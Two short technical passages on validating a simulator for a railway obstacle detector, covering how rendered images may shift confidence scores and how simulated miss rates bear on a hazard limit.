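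The simulator has to reproduce the detector's scores as well as its answers. Narrowing the gap between the two raw values from 9.2 to 6.9 lowers a score from 99.99 to 99.9 percent. If renderings have this effect because they lack the grain of real photographs, some outputs will be wrongly left out of the top group, and the team will underestimate q. The team can partly check for this without labelling failures by comparing how often the detector reports 99.99 percent on real and simulated pictures of empty track.

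The margin is wide because obstacles are rare, so it doesn't help with the share of obstacles missed. In the earlier example, the hazard limit allowed the train to miss only one obstacle in 10,000 over a whole approach. If the simulation puts that share at one in 20,000, a real share more than twice as high makes the claim false.
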